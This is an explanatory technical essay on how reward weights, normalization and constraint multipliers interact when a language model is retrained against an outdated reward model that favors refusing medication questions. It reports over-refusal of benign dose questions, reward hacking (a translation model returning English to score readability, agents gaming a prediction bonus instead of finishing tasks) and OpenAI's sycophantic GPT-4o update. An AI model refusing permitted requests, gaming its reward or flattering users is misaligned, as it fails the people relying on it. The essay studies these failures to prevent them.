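Covariance is positive when two signals rise and fall together and negative when they move in opposite directions. When signals are unrelated, the covariances are zero and the formula reduces to the signal's SD divided by the total SD. Ichihara and colleagues give an example of two signals with equal written weights and SDs of 1 and 5. The signals' correlations with the total are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first signal has almost no effect on training.

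When the rule and the old reward model conflict, their covariance is negative, and the rule term's correlation with the combined reward can be negative too. Suppose half the replies in a group answer the ibuprofen question and half decline, and let w = 1. The rule term's variance is 0.25 and its covariance with the old reward model is −0.5, so its covariance with the combined reward is −0.25. The rule term and the combined reward each have an SD of 0.5, so their correlation is −1, and training pushes the model directly away from the rule even though the rule's weight is positive.

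Ichihara and colleagues got a similarly lopsided result when they trained small language models to translate English into Japanese. The reward added a score for accuracy to a score for readability, and the readability scores were more spread out. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. Asked for an easily readable Japanese translation, it returned a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. An outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. The experiment shows how spread can decide which signal wins, but it did not test an outdated reward model, because both goals were still wanted.

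Coverage is the share of training prompts to which a signal applies. The old reward model scores every prompt, whereas a medication rule applies only to medication questions. The log-odds formula has no term for coverage because it describes each prompt separately, after training has converged. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts and is trained on a limited number of them, so a rule that rarely applies gets less training. When Mu and colleagues varied the percentage of their safety prompts used in reinforcement learning, using more made the model safer but slightly more prone to over-refuse, and refusal style improved the most.

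The mix of prompts also matters. By default, prompts that called for a gentle refusal were about a quarter as common as prompts that should be answered, and the model's gentle refusals were poor. Making the two groups about equal in size improved the gentle refusals without harming the other safety measures. A developer can therefore strengthen a rule by changing the prompt mix when raising the rule's weight would cause trouble elsewhere.

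Scale and spread also change as the model learns. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Focal Reward* that easy criteria saturate early while hard ones remain unmet, so the influence of a fixed weight changes during training.

### Dividing the summed reward by its spread

Because GRPO's final step divides by the group's SD, a larger weight doesn't always give the winning replies a larger advantage. Suppose two replies in a group of four answer the ibuprofen question and two decline, and replies of the same kind get the same score. At w = 2.1, the answers score 2.1 and the refusals 2.0. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the SD, the advantages are +0.87 and −0.87. At w = 20, the scores are 20 and 2, but the advantages are the same. In this example, the weight affects the advantages only by determining which kind of reply scores higher.

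This makes the switch at w = 2 abrupt. Training pushes at full strength toward declining just below that value and toward answering just above it, so small grading errors near it can reverse the direction. If the grader gives the answers a probability of 0.94 instead of 1, their score at w = 2.1 falls to 1.97 and the refusals win. When the replies in a group also differ in style, the size of w matters again, because the effect depends on how large the lead it creates is relative to the spread in scores from style.

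*Plan-R1* (2025), on trajectory planning, describes dividing by the standard deviation (SD) as a hidden weight of 1/SD on each group of samples, which can distort training when the scale of the rewards is meant to express priorities. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the SD of a summed reward also depends on the covariances between its parts. When the old reward model and the rule term nearly cancel within a group, the SD shrinks, and dividing by it gives the group a larger update than its small net reward difference would suggest. In the paper's example with three signals, one large-scale signal accounts for 91% of the variance, so it almost alone determines the size of the update.

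*GDPO*, a January 2026 NVIDIA paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues, shows that dividing by the SD also erases information. In its example, each group has two replies, scored on two rewards that are each worth 0 or 1. In one group, the first reply earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the sums are 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the SD is 0.7071, which gives advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071. In another group, the second reply earns both rewards, so the sums are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the SD is 1.4142. The advantages are again −0.7071 and +0.7071, so a reply that meets both goals gets no more credit than one that meets a single goal.

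Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. The group with sums of 0 and 1 still gets advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071, but the group with sums of 0 and 2 now gets −1.4142 and +1.4142. Normalizing again across the whole batch keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards. The written weights multiply the normalized values, so differences in the rewards' scales no longer distort the weights' effect.

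Liu, Dong and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO by training models to call software tools, with one reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and another of 0 or 1 for the right format. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 30.2% accuracy and used the correct format 76.3% of the time with GRPO, compared with 32.8% and 80.7% with GDPO. The gains were smaller for a model twice that size, from 39.2% to 40.9% in accuracy and from 81.6% to 82.2% in format.

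The rewards for mathematics conflicted more directly, because one favored correct answers and the other favored answers under 4,000 tokens. On problems from the AIME competition, training a small model with GRPO cut the share of answers over the limit from 91.5% to 10.8% but lowered accuracy from 29.8% to 23.1%. GDPO cut the share to 6.5% and lowered accuracy only to 29.4%.

Even then, the written weight was a poor guide to behavior. Liu, Dong and colleagues held the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 in training a larger model. On AIME, the share of answers over the limit shifted by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method, and it clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. In the small model's runs, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within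 about the first 100 steps. An old preference that the starting model already follows is similarly easy to learn, so halving the old reward model's weight may change very little.

Other groups report gains from separate normalization. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that generate many tokens in parallel. They found that a correctness reward of −1 or 1 often swamped a finer-grained reward for speed, and that normalizing the two separately produced fewer ties and steadier training. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) extended the approach to continuous scores for image captions and found that it improved on GRPO. They also proved that when GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them, it treats any two replies with the same total identically, whatever their individual rewards.

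The gains are not universal. Hu, Jing and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on writing code at four model sizes. The two methods' average scores were within 0.2 points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest.

### What separate normalization does to a conflict

Normalizing the two signals separately makes the outcome of some conflicts more predictable. In the half-and-half group with an old gap of 2, the normalized rule term gives every answer +0.87 and every refusal −0.87, and the normalized old reward model gives the opposite. The normalized values are the same with an old gap of 4, so the rule term wins on both prompts with a weight of 1.5 against an old weight of 1. Without normalization, w = 3 won with a gap of 2 but lost with a gap of 4.

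GDPO cannot remove the conflict, however. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example in which three replies earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and they say that GDPO, unlike GRPO, produces nonzero advantages here. Each reward's normalized values are nonzero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero. The developer still has to decide which signal should win and set the weights accordingly.

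The cost is that dividing by a tiny spread turns a trivial difference into a full-size one. In this illustrative group of four replies, the old reward model scores all four almost identically:

| Reply | Rule feature | Old score | Plain sum | Sum after separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.30 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 1.01 | 2.01 | +0.48 |
| Refusal 1 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 | −0.48 |
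| Refusal 2 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 | +0.30 |

With a plain sum and w = 1, both answers score about a point above both refusals. Normalizing each signal separately and weighting them equally puts the second refusal above the first answer because of a 0.03 difference in the old score. The old reward model scored the replies to this prompt almost the same, but normalization gave it nearly as much influence as the rule. Normalization can also exaggerate a small difference in the rule term, such as when the grader's probabilities are 0.98 for one reply and 0.99 for another.

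This magnification can ruin a training run. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, plus a small bonus for predicting what the agent would observe next. Early in training, every attempt in a group often failed, so almost all the variation in reward came from the bonus. GRPO divided the reward differences by this small spread, which scaled the bonus up to full strength. The agents learned to predict their observations perfectly and stopped completing tasks.

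Lowering the bonus's written weight did not help. Wang tried 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 and found peak advantages of about 7 to 9 in every case, with no trend, and final success rates of 0% or 1%. This is because, when the bonus is the only thing that varies, multiplying it by a constant multiplies both the differences and the SD by that constant, and the two cancel. When Wang removed only the division by the SD, the agents did as well as those trained without the bonus. The failed runs divided the summed reward by the SD, so the problem isn't limited to separate normalization. But a summed reward has a tiny spread only when no signal varies much or when opposed signals nearly cancel, whereas separate normalization magnifies every weak signal regardless of the others.

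*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the minimum error in each prompt's estimated update grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the reward, so prompts whose rewards differ least get the noisiest updates. Training for graphics-processor code in *AMDKernelVault* (2026) collapsed for this reason, as most samples early on earned one of the same two low scores. Turning off the division solved the problem.

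*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's collection of training logs, reports that four variants of GDPO failed to beat a simpler baseline. According to the logs, giving every signal equal influence diluted the correctness signal, which should have dominated. This explanation fits the arithmetic, but the evidence for it is weak because one variant crashed or was unstable, another ran out of memory, and the logs include no controlled comparison.

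Leaving out the division doesn't always work either. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried it on tool calling, and the model never learned the required format, scoring 0% against 76.3% with ordinary GRPO. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, so without any normalization the format reward probably had too little influence. For an old reward model under revised rules, the safer choice depends on how much the spread of its scores varies between prompts. A single rescaling for the whole training run, like the running mean and SD that DeepMind used for Sparrow, corrects the overall scale without magnifying near-ties on individual prompts. But it leaves large gaps on some prompts, so the weight still has to be big enough for those.

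### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A new signal can also weaken an old one that the developer wanted to keep. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an explanation on May 2.

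According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favor agreeable replies, so the new signal probably rewarded some sycophantic replies that the primary signal discouraged.

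Adding a new signal can dilute an existing one even if no one lowers the existing signal's written weight. Suppose a primary signal is the only one in the reward, so its correlation with the GRPO advantage is 1. If a developer adds an unrelated signal with the same spread, the correlation drops to 0.71. If the new signal opposes the old one, the correlation drops further. This example is only an illustration, as OpenAI has not said how it normalizes or combines its rewards.

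OpenAI's offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model. As with refusal style under unit weights, the main measures did not cover the behavior that changed.

In the ibuprofen example the developer wants the new signal to win, but in OpenAI's case the older signal was the protective one, so newer terms should not always overpower older reward models. OpenAI, with full access to its own training records, blamed a shift in the balance among reward signals for a failure in a widely used product. It called this explanation an "early assessment" and gave no weights, score gaps or results from a model trained without the feedback signal. The same update included the changes to memory and data, so OpenAI's account cannot show how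 much of the sycophancy came from the new reward.

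## Compromise replies and mixed behavior

The two-reply calculation put the switch from declining to answering at w = 2. A language model can also write something in between, so training on two opposed signals need not end in a plain refusal or a full answer. Three other outcomes are possible:

- A *compromise reply* is a single reply that partly satisfies both signals, such as a half answer wrapped in warnings.
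- *Mixed behavior* means that the model follows the old preference in some samples or on some prompts and the new rule in others. Each reply on its own is still a plain refusal or a plain answer.
- *Cancellation* means that the two signals are equal and opposite, so different replies earn the same combined reward and training has no reason to prefer any of them.

An average score can hide which of these has happened. If the rule feature averages 0.6 on medication questions, the model may always write a half answer that scores 0.6, or it may state the full dose 60% of the time and refuse otherwise. A developer can tell the two apart only by sampling several replies to each prompt and checking the spread of their scores.

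### The half answer

Consider a reply to the ibuprofen question that calls the drug safe for most adults in limited amounts, adds several warnings and sends the user to a pharmacist for the actual number. Suppose the old reward model scores it 1.5, because it resembles the refusals that past labelers liked. Suppose the rule feature is 0.6, because the grader is unsure whether the reply gives the requested information. As before, the refusal scores 2 and 0 on the two signals, and the full answer scores 0 and 1. These illustrative scores give the following combined rewards:

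| Written weight w | Refusal | Half answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The half answer has the highest combined reward for every w between 0.83 and 3.75. At w = 3, the weight that hinge fitting produced from the refusal and the full answer alone, the half answer scores 3.3 and the next-best reply scores 3.0. The fitting data contained no half answers, so the error rate on it was zero. The developer would not notice the problem until the model being trained started writing half answers.

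Adding the half answer to the fitting data raises the required weight, because the full answer must now outscore the half answer by the margin of 1. This requires w − (1.5 + 0.6w) ≥ 1, or w ≥ 6.25. The higher weight also amplifies grader errors, so an error of 0.1 in the grader's probability now shifts the reward by about 0.6 instead of 0.3.

Weight decay can stop the fit before the weight is large enough for the full answer to win, as it did for the rare prompts with a larger old gap. If the data contains equal numbers of the three pairs that the rules rank (full over refusal, full over half, and half over refusal), the upward push on the weight just above w = 3 is 0.13. The downward pull from weight decay is 0.15, so the weight stays at 3 and the half answer still wins.

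The penalty for moving away from the starting model affects how often the trained model writes the half answer. If the starting model wrote each kind of reply a third of the time, then with β = 0.5 and w = 3 the best balance is about 62% half answers, 34% full answers and 5% refusals. With only two possible replies, the same settings gave 88% full answers.

If the starting model wrote half answers only 5% of the time and split the rest evenly, training raises the share of half answers to just 14%. Lowering the penalty weight β to 0.1 raises that share to 68%. A weak penalty makes it easier for training to find a compromise that the starting model rarely wrote and that a developer would be unlikely to see in samples taken before training.

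### When a weighted sum can select a compromise

Some half answers cannot earn the highest combined reward at any value of w. Each reply can be plotted as a point, with its old score on the horizontal axis and its rule feature on the vertical axis. A straight line joins the refusal at (2, 0) to the full answer at (0, 1). Points with the same combined reward also lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on w. Maximizing the reward means sliding that second line outward to the last reply it can reach. That reply can be a half answer only if it lies above the line joining the refusal and the full answer. The half answer here does, because its rule feature is 0.6 at an old score of 1.5, where the joining line has a height of 0.25.

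This can be checked quickly without a graph. Let a be the share of the old score gap that the half answer keeps, here 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and let b be the share of the rule gap that it gains, here 0.6. At the weight where the refusal and the full answer tie, both score G above a hypothetical reply that has the lower old score and the lower rule score of the two. The half answer scores (a + b) · G above that reply, so it can win at some weight exactly when a + b is greater than 1. It wins between (1 − a) / b and a / (1 − b) times the tie weight, which again gives 0.83 and 3.75.

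Suppose the old reward model scores a vaguer half answer 0.8 and the rule feature scores it 0.3. Its shares are 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 0.7. At w = 2 it gets a total reward of 1.4, while the refusal and the full answer each get 2. The refusal also beats it at lower weights, and the full answer beats it at higher weights. As w passes 2, the highest-reward reply therefore changes directly from the refusal to the full answer. The KL penalty makes the change in the model's replies more gradual. With β = 0.5 and equal starting shares, the half answer still makes up 13% of replies at w = 2, but it is never the most common kind at any weight.

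Neither extreme beats this vaguer reply on both signals at once, so it belongs to the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option improves on for every goal. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) states that a fixed weighted sum finds only the parts of the front that bulge outward. Its method changes the weights during training to reach the parts that curve inward. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* makes the same point about fixed sums and adds that a sum lets a gain on one goal make up for a violation of another. The stronger half answer benefits from this because its old score makes up for failing to give the dose.

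Missing some compromises is less of a loss because a mixture of refusals and answers can score better on average. A model that refuses 60% of the time and answers 40% of the time averages 1.2 on the old signal and 0.4 on the rule, beating the vaguer half answer on both. If training could produce any mixture, the model's average scores could reach every point on the line joining the scores for refusing and answering. But each user receives only one reply, so a developer who wants every user to get a moderate answer cannot rely on a mixture.

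Partial credit from the rule term helps create the compromise. If the grader had given the stronger half answer 0.25 or less, no weight could have made it the best reply. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a related effect in small language models that had to learn two constraints, though its experiments did not involve an outdated reward model. Rewarding partly correct outputs could slow training, and rewarding only fully correct ones could teach both constraints faster. Strict scoring has a drawback when the starting model almost never gives a full answer, because nearly every reply then gets zero from the rule term.

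### Do reward models like half answers?

Whether a real half answer lies outside the line depends largely on how the old reward model scores it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a similar kind of reply, which they call partial compliance. It gives general information without usable details and never openly refuses. They compared it with a direct refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that redirects the user to a safer topic, and full compliance.

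Zheng and colleagues had 480 people rate 3,840 replies to questions that could have an innocent or a harmful motive. Participants liked full compliance best, followed by partial compliance, which damaged their perceptions less than half as much as a direct refusal did. But five widely used reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, often ranked partial compliance last among the four ways of withholding an answer when given the same kinds of reply. Nine language models also used it less often than the other refusal styles.

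If an old reward model scores a half answer below both the refusal and the full answer, *a* is negative, and the half answer can never score highest overall unless the rule term ranks it above the full answer. A reward model fitted to choices like those of the 480 participants could instead score the half answer highly and make it likely. The reward models in the study disagreed with each other, and two ranked full compliance first on harmful-looking questions whatever the user's motive. The study did not train any language model on these scores. A developer can check a particular old reward model before training by writing a few half answers for each revised rule and scoring them.

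### Mixed behavior across samples and prompts

Under a weighted sum of rewards, a model that sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it earns an average reward between those of the two replies, so mixing them cannot score higher than always giving the higher-scoring one. A model may still mix them because the KL penalty keeps some probability on replies that the starting model gave, because training stopped early, or because the two rewards are nearly equal. Two people who ask the same question can then get different replies, and one of them may get the dose only by asking again.

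A model can show mixed behavior across prompts even if it always responds the same way to each one. The table gives illustrative combined rewards at w = 3 for three medication questions. For the antacid question, the half answer has the same scores as the vaguer reply above. For the sleeping pill question, the old reward model favors refusing by 4 points instead of 2.

| Question | Refusal | Half answer | Full answer | Best reply |
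|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen dose | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | half answer |
| Antacid dose | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | full answer |
| Sleeping pill dose | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | refusal |

A single weight produces three different behaviors under one rule. The model follows the rule on a third of medication questions, but on the ibuprofen and sleeping-pill questions, more training with the same rewards would strengthen the wrong behavior. A developer who sees only the overall rate, without a breakdown by question, would miss this and might conclude that training is a third of the way there.

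Developers sometimes want a model to behave differently on different prompts. Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, trained voice assistants that think while the user is still talking. A uniform preference for brevity damaged the models' ability to chain several tool calls together, which requires the opposite of brevity. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies could improve one conflicting sub-goal only at the expense of another. Reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on the type of task improved every measure of correctness and raised the share of streaming tasks completed from 48% to 73%. Li and Shi wanted to keep all of their sub-goals, whereas a developer who revises a rule has dropped one. Their result still supports checking whether two signals conflict on all prompts or only on certain kinds.

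### Cancellation

Suppose the model writes only refusals and full answers, and w is exactly 2. Every reply then has a combined reward of 2. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this for a single right-or-wrong reward, where it happens when all replies in a group are right or all are wrong. The paper warns that loss curves and accuracy can look stable while the updates do nothing. In this conflict, the advantages are zero even though the replies differ, as with the opposed rewards in the example from Liu, Dong and colleagues.

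When the old preference and the new rule cancel out, the reward difference in the log-odds formula is zero, so the chance of answering stays at its starting value. A model that started out declining 99% of medication questions will still decline 99% of them. The old behavior therefore usually persists.

A good half answer changes this. In the first table, its lead over its best rival is largest at w = 2, at 0.7, compared with 0.1 at w = 1 and 0.3 at w = 3. When the two extremes cancel, neither draws training away from the half answer, and training moves toward it as soon as the model writes one.

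Exact cancellation over many prompts is unlikely because old score gaps vary, and a small change in w breaks any single tie. This makes it possible to tell cancellation from a different fault, in which all the replies in a group are of the same kind. *Studying the Korean Word-Chain Game with RLVR* (2025) describes a language model learning a game in which each word must start with the last syllable of the previous one. Korean also lets players change certain syllables at the start of a word, but the model never learned to use this exception. On prompts where it applied, all the model's answers followed the basic rule, so they got the same reward and provided no signal about the exception. Changing the scale of the rewards made no difference, but rewriting the reward to enforce the exception improved the model's play.

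### Training on opposed rewards without averaging them

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a case in which two rewards cancel completely. They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to continue a sequence of three whole numbers. One reward gives +1 if all the new numbers match the last number of the prompt in being odd or even, −1 if all of them are the opposite, and 0 if they are mixed. The other reward is the negative of the first, so their average is zero for every possible output.

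Ordinary policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, train on that average, and after 2,048 training steps they left the model's results the same as the untrained model's. Multiplying the reward by a bonus for varied outputs did not help because the reward was zero to begin with.

The alternative that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), keeps the rewards separate for longer. In its main version:

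1. The model writes several replies to a prompt.
2. For each reward separately, the algorithm finds the best score among those replies.
3. It averages these best scores over the rewards.
4. Each reply gets credit for how much the best scores would fall without it.

In a simplified version of the ibuprofen example, the old signal scores refusals 1 and answers 0, the new rule does the reverse, and both have equal weight. If the model writes two replies, each answering with probability p, the expected value of step 3 is ½ + p(1 − p). This is 0.5 if the model always refuses or always answers, and reaches its maximum of 0.75 at p = 0.5. Unlike a weighted sum, ROSA therefore rewards a mixture directly.

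On the number task, about half of the ROSA-trained model's single outputs satisfied a given reward. When the researchers drew more outputs per prompt, the model produced both kinds. This is mixed behavior by design, and GX-Chen and colleagues also derive how the mixture depends on the weights. With two such rewards of weights α₁ and α₂, and n replies per prompt, the share of replies that satisfy the first reward is

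p₁ = 1 − α₁^(−1/(n−1)) / ( α₁^(−1/(n−1)) + α₂^(−1/(n−1)) )

If the new rule has a weight of 0.9 and the old preference 0.1, a model trained with two replies per prompt follows the new rule 90% of the time. With eight replies, it does so only 58% of the time. Developers often use more replies to get steadier updates, but this moves the model closer to an even split between the old and new behavior.

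Larger experiments trained Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. In one, four rewards each required a correct solution within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA covered all four ranges without losing accuracy. In another, eight judges scored each solution, but only six, three or one of them, depending on the run, scored it against the correct answer, and the training algorithm had no information about which. In all three cases, ROSA performed better than ordinary training and two cautious methods, which used the judges' lowest score and their average score minus the standard deviation.

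These results suit cases where nobody knows which reward is right, or where several kinds of answer are equally good. In a rule revision, however, the developer has decided that declining is wrong. With a weight of 0.9 on the new rule and eight replies per prompt, ROSA's target would still be refusal on 42% of the medication questions. ROSA is better suited to preferences that remain uncertain in the old reward model, such as competing tastes in style, than to a preference the developer has withdrawn.

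### New rules against a frozen reward in robot simulation

An experiment with simulated robots resembles a conflict between revised rules and an old learned reward, though it involves no language models. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a reward model learned from demonstrations, which gives high scores to robot states that resemble the demonstrated ones. They keep this model frozen and apply patches that lower the reward around states that break a new rule. A patch has its full effect at its center and fades with distance. The standard procedure accepts a patch only after checking that it does not lower the reward for demonstrated behavior that should stay.

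In the most relevant experiment, the new rules contradicted the demonstrations. The experiment used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns 10 points each time it passes another marker ahead of it. The new rules limited its speed, body tilt and hip-joint speed, and about 78% of the training states broke at least one of these limits. The robot still earned points for moving forward while breaking the rules, so the task reward did not discourage violations.

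Malomgré and Simoens compared the patches with checking the rules at every step of training. The hard check sets the learned reward to zero when the robot leaves the permitted range, and the smooth check lowers it gradually.

| Learned reward during training | Task return | Steps that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| With local patches | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| With a hard check at every step | 0.20 | 1.9% |
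| With a smooth check at every step | 1.72 | 1.6% |

The patches nearly doubled the task return, but the robot still broke a rule most of the time. A narrower set of patches aimed only at hip speed cut violations further, to 70.4%, with a return of 3.30. The checks almost eliminated violations, but the robot hardly moved under the hard check, so its 1.9% violation rate does not show that it could do the task while following the rules. A language model could reach a similarly low violation rate on a rule against harmful medical advice by saying nothing useful about medicine.

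A separate analysis of Ant with slightly different limits suggests why the patches did so little. A set of 1,063 patches noticeably reduced the reward on only 21.4% of the demonstrated states that broke a rule. The average learned reward for rule-breaking states fell from 0.63 to 0.54, while the reward for states that followed the rules was unaffected. The task reward also outweighed the learned reward, and patches did reduce violations when the learned reward was the only one. The equivalent for a language model would be a rule term that covers a few versions of an outdated refusal while other versions still score well.

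The evidence from these runs is weak. Each method had five runs, and most of them stopped after about 480,000 to 490,000 of the planned million steps. The table's figures are averages without any measure of spread. Training also began near demonstrated states to make learning easier. Malomgré and Simoens call the results exploratory.

Another experiment used rules that the demonstrations neither followed nor contradicted. Eight simulated walkers shared narrow corridors, with new rules to keep to the right and keep their distance from walls and one another. Patches raised the share of time spent on the right-hand side from 50% to 98% and cut collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per agent. At a matched rate of 0.90 collisions per agent, the walkers got more of their task done with patches (3.83) than with a strict check (3.03) or a graded one (3.63). The body, task and rules all differ from those in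 the Ant experiment, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of contradicting the demonstrations. The difference in results is consistent with the arithmetic of score gaps, in which a small correction is enough when the old reward is neutral but not when it strongly favors behavior the new rule forbids.

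## When behavior swings during training

Mixed behavior can be seen in a single saved copy of a model, while oscillation appears only across several copies. For example, a model declines most ibuprofen questions at one checkpoint, answers most of them a few hundred training steps later, and then goes back to declining. Conflict between two training signals does not cause oscillation by itself. No published study has measured oscillation in a language model trained on an old reward model plus revised rules. The evidence on its causes comes from calculations, simulated robots, and language models trained on two goals that both still matter.

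### Why fixed signals settle

The two-reply calculation found the best probability of answering by setting the derivative of the training objective to zero. With both signals, the weights and β fixed, that derivative falls as the probability rises, because its only changing part is −β times the log-odds. The objective therefore has a single peak, which is at 88% for w = 3, β = 0.5 and an even start. A model that answers 70% of the time gains by answering more, and one that answers 95% of the time gains by answering less. A larger old score gap moves the peak but does not add a second one.

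Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) give the general version for any number of replies in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They also point out that it is limited because training adjusts a network's parameters rather than its probabilities directly, so there may no longer be a single hill.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, prove a weaker result that does cover neural networks. They train directly on preference pairs, with one loss per goal and fixed weights. If the step size is small enough, the gradient of the weighted loss shrinks toward zero, so training settles instead of circling. Their method corrects for goals whose updates point in opposing directions, but the theorem also holds without this correction, when training simply minimizes the weighted sum of the losses. Citing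 older work, they also write that naively combining conflicting preferences can make training unstable. Since the theorem requires small steps and its bound has no term for noise, large steps and sampling noise are the likely causes of instability when the weights are fixed.

### Telling a swing from noise

A developer has to sample several replies to the same prompts at every checkpoint to see a swing. A model with mixed behavior might answer about 60% of medication questions at each checkpoint, while one whose behavior swings might answer 20%, then 80%, then 20%.

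Small samples can make behavior appear to swing when the model has not changed. If the true rate of a behavior is 50% and the developer grades 100 replies per checkpoint, each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 7. Gaps of 10 points will then occur regularly. With 1,000 replies per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2 points.

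In the mathematics runs by Liu, Dong and colleagues, the correctness reward under GRPO began to fall after about 400 steps, which they call a partial training collapse. They do not report that the reward recovered and fell again, so the reported change is a single reversal rather than an oscillation.

Averaging scores across checkpoints is sensible for comparing methods, but it can make a model that swung back and forth between those checkpoints look steady. Baldo and colleagues report an end-of-training score that averages the checkpoints evaluated between steps 150 and 200, and Mu and colleagues average five checkpoints.

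### Weights that adjust themselves

Choosing a written weight by hand is awkward, so some developers set a target and let an algorithm find the weight. Suppose the target is that the model declines no more than 10% of medication questions. The weight on the rule term becomes a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which rises while the model misses the target and falls once it meets it:

λₖ₊₁ = max( 0, λₖ + K · (Jₖ − d) )

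Here Jₖ is the measured share of questions declined at step k, d is the limit of 0.1, and K sets how fast λ moves. With an old gap of 2, β = 0.5 and an even start, the model declines exactly 10% of the time at λ ≈ 3.1. The trouble lies in how λ gets there:

1. The model starts out declining nearly everything, so λ climbs by almost 0.9K per step.
2. λ passes 3.1. The model needs many more updates to change its behavior, and λ keeps climbing in the meantime because the model still declines too often.
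3. The share of questions declined reaches 10%. Only now does λ stop rising, so it is at its highest just as the model meets the target. The model carries on past it, and may begin answering questions that it should still refuse.
4. λ starts to fall, but by 0.1K per step at most. Eventually it drops below 3.1, the model drifts back toward declining, and the cycle can start again.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies these swings as a known problem in control engineering. The multiplier adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind what it controls. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the swings to multiplier adjustments that lag behind rapid shifts in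 behavior.

The KL penalty does not necessarily prevent these swings. Li, Ju and Shroff built a toy problem with one prompt and two replies. The first reply scores 1 for helpfulness and the second 0, but a safety constraint allows the first at most 30% of the time. The starting model already gives the first reply 30% of the time, so the best solution is to leave it unchanged, with a multiplier of 1. At that value, the two replies have equal combined rewards. Yet with β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6 for both the model and the multiplier, training with ordinary updates never stopped swinging.

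Working through the update for small departures from the best point shows why. If the model and the multiplier both update from the previous step's values, the swings die out only when

multiplier step size · p(1 − p) < β

The left side is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126, which is above 0.05, so each swing is larger than the last. Reducing the multiplier step from 0.6 to 0.2 would lower the left side to 0.042, and the swings would fade.

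In such cases, theory guarantees only that the average over the whole run approaches the target. The guarantee doesn't cover the last checkpoint, which is the one developers release.

### What constrained training of language models found

The best-known language-model example did not report any swings. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, both on human comparisons. They then maximized helpfulness while keeping the average cost under a limit. Their multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

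ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α · λₖ · Jₖ

Jₖ is now the average cost relative to the limit, estimated with a moving average of the cost model's scores. The moving average smooths out noise, but it includes scores for replies from earlier versions of the model, which adds to the delay. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for multimodal models, keeps both the update and the moving average.

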